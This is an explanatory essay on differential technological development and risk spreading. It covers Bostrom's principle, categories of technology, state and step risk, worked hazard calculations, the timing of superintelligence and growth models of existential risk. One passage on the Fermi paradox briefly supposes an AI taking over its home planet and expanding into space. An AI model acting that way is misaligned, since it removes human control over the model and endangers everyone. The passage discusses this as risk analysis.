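# Developing safety technologies before dangerous ones, and spreading risk across many projects

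## What do the two strategies propose?

Differential technological development and risk spreading are two strategies for surviving the arrival of dangerous technology. In differential technological development, governments, funders and researchers speed up technologies that lower a danger and slow down those that create it, so that protection arrives first, or at least soon after the danger. Risk spreading means dividing a dangerous or uncertain undertaking among several developers, methods or places, so that one mistake does not determine the outcome for everybody.

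The Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, may be the earliest example of people trying to put protection ahead of danger, according to the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and developed and taught techniques for defending besieged cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Current writing on the subject deals mostly with synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

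### Differential technological development

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might end. Bostrom argued that somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, even if it is banned, because the world contains many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. An imperfect ban is enough for some dangers, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, where a treaty can tolerate some cheating. But a single breach could end humanity if the danger is tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed that people try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up the implementation of beneficial ones, particularly any that make other technologies less hazardous.

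In his nanotechnology example, defensive systems should be in place before many independent powers can mount an attack. In his biotechnology example, society should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and delay biological weapons for as long as it can.

Bostrom restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are. This version of the principle is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk (a term explained below), and to "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. Bostrom credits this version to the 2002 paper,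 but he changed "implementation" to "development".

The change matters in practice because delaying implementation means a laboratory can finish a dangerous invention and others can then restrict who uses it and for what, while delaying development requires the laboratory to stop earlier. The change is probably one of emphasis rather than a change of mind, since the 2002 examples already include both. The advice on nanotechnology concerns deployment, and the advice on biological weapons concerns development and spread. But anyone applying the principle has to choose, and Bostrom gave a reason to prefer stopping earlier when he wrote that a secret is extremely hard to contain once many people share it.

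The 2019 version also covers smaller disasters, including any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom's advice was blunter too. He said researchers should not work on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and should think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. He urged them to push ahead with tools for detecting disease outbreaks and covert weapons programmes. Bostrom did not present any of this as a cure, since developing technologies in a better order only delays the danger if attack remains permanently easier than defence.

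The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) observes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that many people shorten both definitions to "work on defence in preference to offence". He doubts that the short version is as clear as it sounds, because well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive.

### Four kinds of technology

Bostrom's division of technologies into dangerous and beneficial is coarse, especially for the beneficial ones, which work in quite different ways. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with four categories.

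- A **risk-increasing technology** does harm, either through a possible catastrophe or through slow damage that people may overlook. A coal-fired power station is an everyday case of the slow kind.
- A **safety technology** modifies the risky technology itself. Carbon capture equipment, which keeps a power station's emissions out of the air, belongs here.
- A **defensive technology** leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the harm it does. Sandberg, who is one of the co-authors, gives seat belts and airbags as examples.
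- A **substitute technology** provides the same benefit at less risk, as solar panels do when they replace the coal.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Sandberg's list of defensive car technologies also includes the crumple zone, which is part of the car's body and could as easily count as a modification of the car. The categories are still useful because they differ in whose cooperation they need. The owner of a power station has to agree to fit carbon capture equipment, and customers have to choose solar panels, but a vaccine maker doesn't need the consent of whoever might release the virus.

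Besides adding categories to Bostrom's work, Sandbrink and his co-authors consider a whole portfolio of technologies, whereas earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. They ask how changing the relative timing of technologies could let one reduce the risk of another. Their leading example is low-emission energy, which governments supported partly to displace more harmful energy sources. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors conclude that both are sometimes possible.

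That finding is modest, and the authors made more modest claims as they revised the paper. In October 2022 they subtitled *Differential technology development* "a responsible innovation principle". By December 2023 they had changed the subtitle to "an innovation governance consideration" and added a warning to the abstract that the approach does not replace broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped Bostrom's term from the title, but the four categories remained through every revision.

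### Risk spreading

Farmers spread risk by planting several crops, and investors by holding many shares. For dangerous technology, "spreading risk" can mean any of three practices, so people who praise "diversity" or "decentralisation" without saying which one they mean can easily misunderstand each other.

One strategy is to spread an undertaking across several companies, laboratories or states that pursue it independently, so that nobody has to rely on the judgement of a single developer. This helps when the undertaking is protective, which Sandberg illustrates with funding. If a dozen foundations consider a good vaccine project and eleven wrongly turn it down, the twelfth can still pay for it. When the undertaking is dangerous, independence adds to the risk, because one mistaken decision to go ahead is enough to cause harm. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise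 even when all the agents mean well and share the same idea of the good, because their estimates vary. If they cannot coordinate or pool what they know, the chance that at least one of them acts in error approaches certainty as their number grows.

Another practice is to pursue safety through several methods at once. Researchers may follow several lines of work because nobody knows which will succeed. Engineers may put several safeguards on one system so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, which is called defence in depth. Sandberg favours a wide variety of tools over a search for one great solution, arguing that a larger set is more likely to include something that suits a new situation. Variety helps less when the methods share a weakness, because a single problem can then defeat them all.

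The remaining practice is to spread people, or whatever else must survive, across places or populations. This doesn't make an accident less likely, but is meant to ensure that somebody survives it. Sandberg imagines a history in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons, so that humanity might already have had settlements away from Earth when nuclear weapons were invented. Nuclear war would then have been much less likely to end the species. This example combines both strategies, since the different order of invention makes the separate populations possible. Distance protects only against dangers that stay where they start. Among the remote possibilities in his 2002 survey, Bostrom included a physics experiment that triggers a collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light, so no settlement would be far enough away to escape.

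Each additional settlement or safeguard lowers the risk, because humanity survives if one separate population does, and one safeguard that holds is enough to prevent a disaster. But each additional developer of something that could harm the whole world may raise the risk, since one developer's failure may be enough to cause that harm.

### Existential risk, hazard, state risk and step risk

Both strategies use the concept of existential risk, which Bostrom defines as a risk whose bad outcome would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His main historical example was an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He did not count a smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan because humanity could recover from it, although it would kill a vast number of people. The definition also includes futures in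 which everyone survives but nothing further is ever achieved, so a permanent halt to all technology would itself be an existential disaster.

Bostrom treated existential risks separately because trial and error is useless against them. Engineers made cars safer by studying crashes, but nobody will be left to study an extinction, so protective measures have to be ready before the first failure. This is why the timing of inventions gets so much attention.

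Hazard is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and survival, describe it as "the risk of existential catastrophe per period". Even a small hazard adds up to a large risk if it never falls. At a constant 1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

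The danger can accumulate in two ways. A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses the standard example of an asteroid strike. Without any means of deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The usual example is building a very powerful AI system for the first time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this transition risk in their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, and their examples include work at the frontier of virology and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

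Nuclear weapons have posed both kinds of risk. Before the first test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was a step risk, which ended within moments of the test. Ignition later turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The arsenals that followed created a state risk, which has continued for as long as the missiles have stood ready.

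A state risk is a reason to get out of the situation quickly, but a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to delay. Delaying a step helps if people use the time to make it safer. Otherwise, it only prolongs existing state risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes AI as probably the largest step risk and concludes that an extra year of delay might therefore be worthwhile, but not a delay of centuries.

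### Who has to hold back

The two strategies are compatible when the work is protective. Anyone may fund a vaccine or a better detector, and more independent funders mean more chances that somebody will. The strategies conflict over the other half of Bostrom's principle, which is to slow dangerous technologies down. Developing a protection first usually means that someone who could build the dangerous technology now must wait, and waiting achieves little unless everyone else who could build it waits too.

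Bostrom saw the difficulty from the start, asking in 2002 what safety the world would gain if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few less scrupulous ones went ahead. In 2019 he made the same point about individual developers, writing that a careful one may help very little if many careless ones get the same technology soon afterwards. Sandberg argues that discouraging a risky technology requires unanimity, which becomes less stable as more actors have to agree.

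Some advocates respond by dropping most or all of the effort to slow dangerous technologies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a variant called def/acc, short for defensive acceleration. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes it as putting more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing offence. Sandberg leans the same way, partly because new money for a field excites people and a threat to cut funding makes enemies. The plan's weakness is that it relies so heavily on defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world of light regulation in which dangerous AI capabilities spread widely, and points out that defence alone would then have to work in every domain where someone could build a weapon of mass destruction. It predicts that defensive technology would prevent some disasters but not meet that standard.

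If they are right, somebody will have to hold back, and spreading risk across more developers increases the number who must agree to do so. Agreement would be easier with fewer developers, but everyone would then be more exposed to those developers' mistakes.

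## Why does the order in which technologies arrive matter?

It is hard to persuade a laboratory or a government to wait, so anyone who asks them to needs good reasons to think that the order of invention matters. Bostrom argued in 2002 that some people will evade bans on profitable technologies, and that some dangers are too great to allow even one violation. He concluded that people should focus on the speed and order of development, which they can still influence.

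He made the claim about bans mainly for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Nielsen describes an exception, the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, on which the company ASML has a near-monopoly. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China, and similar restrictions still applied in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade. Governments can hold back a technology that depends on such machines more easily than one that a small laboratory could develop.

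Inventions that came surprisingly late give some support to the claim that timing can change. If every invention appeared as soon as it was feasible, funders would have little room to change the timing. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's later work, lists several late inventions. Wheeled luggage appeared only in the 1970s, and people first flew in a hot-air balloon in 1783, although paper lanterns had apparently used the same principle before the year 200. But the discussion presents these examples as unchecked suggestions, and all the delays were accidental, so they don't show that a government can deliberately delay a technology and maintain the delay.

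### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) considered a much broader claim than the one about profitable technologies. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Cutting funding for one line of research may delay a capability, but if the conjecture is true, people will still gain it later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

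Bostrom did not treat the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach, or if people could have developed an important capability but never did, even though research in general continued.

Opponents of research restrictions often reason in a similar way. When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, scientists tend to answer that somebody else will do the work anyway. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject on the EA Forum, repeats Bostrom's observation in *Superintelligence* (2014) that scientists almost never use this argument against an increase in their funding, although it would apply just as well. One explanation is self-interest, and another is national interest. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it but does a larger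 harm to everybody. If the harm is coming regardless, even a fairly altruistic country may decide to take the benefit.

Bostrom thinks the size of the harm from a technology depends on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He can therefore accept that a technology is inevitable and still want to change when it arrives. For example, a weapon is less dangerous if it appears after its countermeasure than if it appears ten years earlier, before the countermeasure exists.

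Without the conjecture, ordering loses its main advantage over a permanent ban. If people could avoid a dangerous capability for ever, giving it up would be safer than planning for its arrival. The conjecture also implies that somebody will eventually build any important defence that is physically possible. Otherwise, humanity might hold a danger back for decades while waiting for a defence that nobody ever builds. A weaker argument for ordering would still hold without the conjecture, as long as the particular danger in question is likely to arrive.

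### A worked example

Suppose a danger arrives in year 10 and the protection against it in year 20. In each year between, there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and afterwards there is none. Humanity gets through one of these years with a probability of 0.98, and through all ten with a probability of 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.82. The total risk is therefore about 18 per cent. For any yearly chance *h* and any gap of *g* years, the formula is:

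total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*g*

Narrowing the gap by five years cuts the total risk to about 10 per cent, whether researchers finish the protection in year 15 or governments delay the danger until year 15. If the protection comes first, there is no risk. Moving both dates by the same number of years doesn't change the risk in this example, which is why Bostrom's principle concerns relative speed.

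If the yearly chance of catastrophe is higher, at 20 per cent, a ten-year gap carries a total risk of about 89 per cent, and halving the gap still leaves about 67 per cent. Most of the benefit then comes from eliminating the last few years of the gap. Partial progress is worth a lot against a danger that builds up slowly, but much less against one that is likely to strike soon after it appears.

The example also assumes perfect protection. If it lowered the yearly chance only to 0.5 per cent, anyone who survived the gap would still face a risk of about 39 per cent over the following century. Improving the protection could then matter more than finishing it early.

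The example describes a state risk. With a step risk, such as the first launch of a very powerful AI system, a safeguard can reduce the risk of the launch only if it is ready beforehand. Shortening the delay from ten years after the launch to one day after would not reduce that risk.

### Defences before weapons

Bostrom's main example in 2002 was advanced nanotechnology. The idea of preparing defences against it was already well known, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler expected researchers to build assemblers, machines that put structures together atom by atom. He feared that somebody would use them to make replicators, which would copy themselves and spread through the natural world like bacteria. He argued that if one country gave up the research, others would carry on. He therefore proposed active shields, defensive machines that would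 hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells do with germs.

Drexler thought this work could start early because engineers can use known physics to design machines that nobody can yet build. He named this kind of study theoretical applied science, and Bostrom later called it arguably the best method for judging whether an imagined technology is feasible. Drexler also suggested sealed laboratories, where researchers could experiment with assemblers but take out only information.

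Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, rejected the plan in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in *Wired*. He thought a shield powerful enough to stop replicators might malfunction and attack living things. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

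Those precedents are weaker than they look because the treaties prohibit weapons, which few companies can sell, while the research Joy wanted to stop could be extremely profitable. His proposal is therefore open to Bostrom's objection that complete bans on profitable technologies fail. Joy's worry about shields is harder to answer, because if a shield is itself dangerous, finishing it early protects against one danger but creates another.

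Bostrom's 2002 paper cites both writers, as Nielsen points out. Bostrom agreed with Drexler that the defences should come first, but described how the plan could go wrong. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built the first assembler, and other laboratories are likely to follow soon. Dangerous replicators are much easier to build than a defence against them. People may already have designed the replicators and put the designs on the internet, in which case designing ahead would have helped the attackers.

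Bostrom thought the only way out was to stop assemblers from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in place. Governments would have to restrict the use of assemblers for a time and monitor them thoroughly, but would not have to ban them. They would pressure any country that refused to join, and use force if nothing else worked. He thought a pre-emptive attack could be justified in such an extreme case, perhaps with compensation for the people of the country attacked. So gaining the few years that a defence needs to catch up might require a war, which the formula above does not take into account.

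Bostrom also wanted vaccines to be developed before biological weapons. This is an easier case than a shield against replicators, which has no everyday use. He noted that measures against an engineered pandemic also help against ordinary epidemics. Monitoring outbreaks, stockpiling treatments and rehearsing quarantines would probably pay for themselves even if nobody ever released an engineered disease.

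But not every protection against disease can come first. Scientists usually need to know something about a pathogen before they can make a vaccine for it. Protective gear and general detection systems don't have this limitation, so they are better candidates to develop in advance.

### Can people separate danger from protection?

The mathematician John von Neumann raised a basic objection to this strategy long before Bostrom named it. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that the sciences and technologies are so intertwined that nobody could permanently suppress the dangerous ones without ending all technological progress. He also thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to sort them. As evidence, he cited governments' efforts to keep secret military science apart from open science, which in his view never succeeded for much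 longer than five years.

Von Neumann meant this as a reason not to rely on restraint, but a delay of five years is useful if the aim is only to change the order in which technologies arrive. In the worked example, delaying the dangerous technology by five years cuts the total risk from about 18 per cent to about 10. Von Neumann's objection applies most strongly to people who want a permanent halt, whereas Bostrom asked for delay.

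A more serious form of the objection is that restraint may also delay the protection. Drexler's shields, for example, need assemblers. If a five-year delay to assemblers also delays the shields by five years, the gap between them stays at ten years. If it delays the shields by three years, the gap shrinks to eight years, and the total risk falls only to about 15 per cent. The benefit of restraint therefore depends on how much of the delay the protection shares, and nobody has a general way to measure that in advance.

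Bostrom's later work contains several examples of such links. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, summarises his discussion of whole brain emulation, which would copy the working of a human brain into a computer. Emulations might be safer than other forms of AI because people would understand their abilities better and the emulations might inherit human motives. But funding emulation research could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying a person, and which Bostrom considered more dangerous.

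Improving human intelligence has a similar double effect. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz's map of the book's arguments, lists it on both sides of the question. More intelligent people might build dangerous AI sooner, but they might also be better at working out how to control it.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom argued that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would reduce existential risk overall, even if faster AI development were harmful in itself. The safety field was much smaller, so the same number of people would enlarge it by a far greater proportion. If, say, 100 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, the additions would double the safety field and increase the development field by 1 per cent. Protection can therefore grow proportionately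 faster than danger even when both fields gain the same number of people. This advantage shrinks as the safety field grows, and it depends on a larger field producing proportionately more protection.

In the same interview, Bostrom warned that research areas are also linked, less visibly, through funding. If one funder pays for a narrow area of bioengineering that reduces risk, other funders might move their support to neighbouring areas that increase it. The first funder would then have paid for good research without changing the order of invention.

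Bostrom considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, unless they come from countries "we identify as responsible". In that case, he thought the extra superiority over possible enemies was an advantage. This advice is hard to apply because rival governments can each consider themselves responsible and hurry for that reason.

Nielsen argues that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. In response to Bostrom's claim that people can get around bans, Nielsen writes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still well worth having. He also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Public opposition never stopped nuclear power as a whole, but even without a direct ban, it plausibly made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody built them.

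The comparison with locks seems weakest in the cases that worried Bostrom, because humanity may not recover from a single escaped replicator the way a householder can recover from a burglary. Even there, an imperfect ban can lower the chance of a breach in any one year. In the worked example, a ban that halves the yearly chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the total chance over ten years to just under 10 per cent, almost exactly what a five-year delay achieves. Bostrom was right that such a ban cannot be the whole plan, because the remaining risk keeps adding up. But it can keep the risk down while others finish the protection, provided it does not delay their work too.

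### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

A technology that is both a danger and a protection is the hardest to place in the sequence. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He thought humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and help with other threats. It would also speed up nanotechnology, shortening the dangerous period between the first replicators and adequate defences, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was for people who wanted superintelligence to come from uploaded human minds, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

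In the worked example, the claim is that superintelligence could shorten a ten-year gap to perhaps one year and cut the total risk from 18 per cent to 2. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make the situation worse. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk, and wonders whether opinion follows whichever danger people are discussing. In 2002, more people were publicly worried about nanotechnology than about AI. Yet he is coming to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will be essential.

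In 2014, Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, for the same reason as before. The blog post *Superintelligence* (2020), which summarizes his book's chapter on strategy, quotes his expectation that a superintelligence would almost eliminate natural dangers such as asteroids and reduce the risk of accidents with new technologies.

Bostrom changed his mind about how soon superintelligence should arrive. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he had come to think faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. He judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk of creating superintelligence.

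In 2002 he had called it desirable to get superintelligence "early", which could mean either before nanotechnology or soon. By 2014 he had separated the two meanings, and thought the best sequence would be slow progress towards superintelligence and even slower progress towards nanotechnology. Consistent with this, he told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk, partly because it could improve computer hardware and so speed up AI.

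Bostrom's later view depends on the risk of waiting being small, and *Superintelligence 27* includes a challenge to that estimate from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading through space, so some step between the birth of a star and such a civilisation must be extremely difficult. If humanity has not yet reached that step, the step is unlikely to be runaway AI, because an AI that took over its home planet and expanded into space would be visible too. The danger would more likely be something else, possibly something that comes before AI, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom assumed. But the difficult step may be in the past, perhaps in the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible civilisations is no reason to hurry.

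Another argument in the book supports starting research on superintelligence early, but not finishing it early. In Betz's reconstruction, society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier has less advanced tools, so it takes longer and leaves more time for preparation. The argument depends on nobody preparing seriously before then, and it no longer applies once a large effort exists.

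Bostrom's newer working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, seems to favour less delay than the book, largely because it considers only the interests of people alive now, most of whom will otherwise die of ageing and disease within decades. In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it succeeds. Launching it at once then increases their expected lifespan if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

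That is a choice between launching now and never launching. When people in the model can also wait while safety improves, waiting is often better. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety work reduces it by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety improves at the same rate, the best delay is more than nine years. For many settings, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

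None of this withdraws the 2014 book's advice. The book already said that people who count only the present generation have reason to hurry, while those who also count future generations have more reason to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the second group's calculation for later work. Both works recommend putting safety measures in place before the launch, whatever the best launch date is.

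### When safety work is worth most

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argued that even if protection has to be ready first, only some kinds of work on it should start immediately. People see distant threats poorly, so somebody who spends a decade on AI safety may discover that another danger was more urgent, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it could make specific research done early worth less than a tenth as much as the same effort later.

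Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Changing direction sooner saves more wasted effort, and earlier training and better organisation bring benefits for longer. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later, although Ord cautioned that a movement can grow so fast that it loses its values or collapses. He thought these activities could be ten times as valuable early on.

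Some research also has to start early because researchers must complete its stages one after another, as builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Hiring more researchers at the last moment cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect, and the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing priorities, building skills and attracting others, and leave most specific research until afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that helps people choose priorities or gives the field academic credibility. This advice relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The leading researchers among them said 2050.

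The decade that Ord set aside for preparation ended in 2024, so by his own schedule the specific research should now have begun in earnest. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that the evidence cannot settle when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their joint portfolio of work around this uncertainty. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. That leaves less time than he assumed in 2014 for research that has to be done in stages. If work began in 2026 on a safety method that needed fifteen years of consecutive steps, the method would be ready in 2041, a year after the median date in the survey.

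## Would speeding up or slowing down all technology work as well?

To change the order of inventions, someone has to distinguish dangerous technologies from protective ones and treat them differently. Changing the pace of all technology would avoid that problem. Some people want to slow all development, an idea Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace back at least to the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth. Others want to speed it up so that society gets through its most dangerous period sooner.

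### How pace affects the total risk

The total hazard adds up the state risk at each level of technology and the step risk of each transition:

total hazard = (*h*₁*T*₁ + *h*₂*T*₂ + …) + (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

Here *h* is the yearly hazard at each level, *T* is the number of years spent at that level, and *s* is the hazard of each step. The chance of survival is e^(−total hazard), where e is about 2.718.

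If all technology advances twice as fast, society spends half as long at each level of technology, so the first bracket halves. The second bracket stays the same because society still takes every step. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings any black ball out sooner but doesn't change how many the urn contains.

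In the earlier example, a danger arrived in year 10 and its protection in year 20, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The gap contributes a hazard of 10 × 0.02, or 0.20. If creating the dangerous technology also carries a step hazard of 0.05, the total hazard is 0.25, which means a risk of about 22 per cent. Halving every date brings the danger to year 5 and the protection to year 10, so the gap shrinks to five years. The total hazard then falls to 0.15 and the risk to about 14 per cent. Doubling every date instead raises the risk to about 36 per cent. However, no increase in speed can bring the risk below about 5 per cent, because the step hazard remains.

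Reordering can achieve more, since protection that is ready by year 10 removes the gap and may lower the step hazard too.

A temporary pause in all technology has a different effect from a lasting slowdown. If everybody stops for five years before the danger exists, the gap stays the same. If they stop during the gap, it grows to fifteen years and adds 0.10 to the total hazard. A general pause therefore never helps in this example. A pause that exempted work on the protection could help, but it would not be a general one.

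The effect of pace depends on how much of the danger is state risk. The EA Forum entry on the subject suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. But some human-made risks, such as nuclear arsenals, are state risks, so that inference is too hasty.

In 2020, Philip Trammell distinguished more carefully between the risk from existing technologies and the risk from future ones. He was commenting on Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a forum post presenting the first draft of their model. A participant had cited Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 per cent risk from human activity over the next century. Trammell replied that most of this came from technologies Ord expected later in the century. He supposed, for illustration, that the present hazard was 1 per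 cent per century, and guessed that most of it came from existing weapons and climate instability, so halting growth might reduce it only to 0.8 per cent.

At that rate, a halted world would take about 26 centuries to accumulate a 19 per cent risk. But humanity would still have to face the postponed dangers if growth ever resumed, and if it never did, even a risk of 0.8 per cent per century would eventually make catastrophe nearly certain.

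The case for delaying a single large step, such as creating superintelligence, depends on how fast the step is becoming safer compared with how fast other risks are building up. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each further year of safety work would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 per cent a year, so they give almost no reason to hurry, though other human-made dangers could. But McAleese was considering a delay to AI while safety research continues, which changes the order of development as well as its pace.

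### Growth and the willingness to pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have developed the most detailed case for speeding everything up. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology and never quite reaches zero, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough. If advancing technology never drives it towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it falls towards zero too slowly, a permanent acceleration can make survival possible. If it already falls fast enough, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. In this model, acceleration can therefore help but not hurt, while permanent stagnation guarantees a catastrophe. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear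 standoffs of the past century again.

This model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore added a planner who can trade consumption for safety, by banning risky products or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard becomes:

hazard = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum that society could consume, *x* is the share of that maximum it actually consumes, and *k* is a constant. In the simulation, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share consumed cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that does both consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard.

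This is possible because they assume that *β* is larger than *α*, which means that a richer society can always buy more protection without giving up anything it already has. If *β* were no larger than *α*, society could avoid a catastrophe only by letting its consumption fall towards zero, and the speed of growth would make no difference.

The planner maximises people's wellbeing and gives less weight to the distant future. While society is poor, extra goods are worth a lot, so the planner gives up none of them and the hazard rises with technology. Once society is rich, extra goods add little and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists describe for pollution. The hazard eventually falls fast enough for lasting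 survival only if *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. They use 1.5, a typical estimate from macroeconomics.

The simulation starts in 1949, with settings chosen so that the hazard today is about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of lasting survival is about 65 per cent. Although the model favours growth, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in protection that cut the hazard by less than 3 per cent at every date would do as much good.

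In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that growth lowers risk by bringing technological solutions sooner and by making society willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

Some evidence suggests that richer societies do pay more for safety. Clancy (2024) reviews this research in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* and reports that health has taken a growing share of research and of overall spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. He describes the evidence as correlational. It also mostly concerns harms that a country can reduce for its own citizens, so it may not apply to dangers that countries create for one another.

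### When faster growth does harm

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose protection improves over time at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology, and the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is the time in years. If technology stays at its starting level of 1, the total hazard over all time is 1, and the chance of survival is about 37 per cent. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival falls to about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Protection from laws and international agreements might improve in this way, because negotiations don't necessarily speed up when research does.

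Speed can also make each step more dangerous, because a society that runs many experiments at once may be less able to watch each of them. In the calculation above, a step was equally risky at any pace. Suppose instead that the step hazard rises in proportion to the pace. If *m* is the pace compared with today's, the total hazard is 0.20/*m* + 0.05*m*. It is 0.25 at today's pace, falls to its minimum of 0.20 at twice that pace, and returns to 0.25 at four times.

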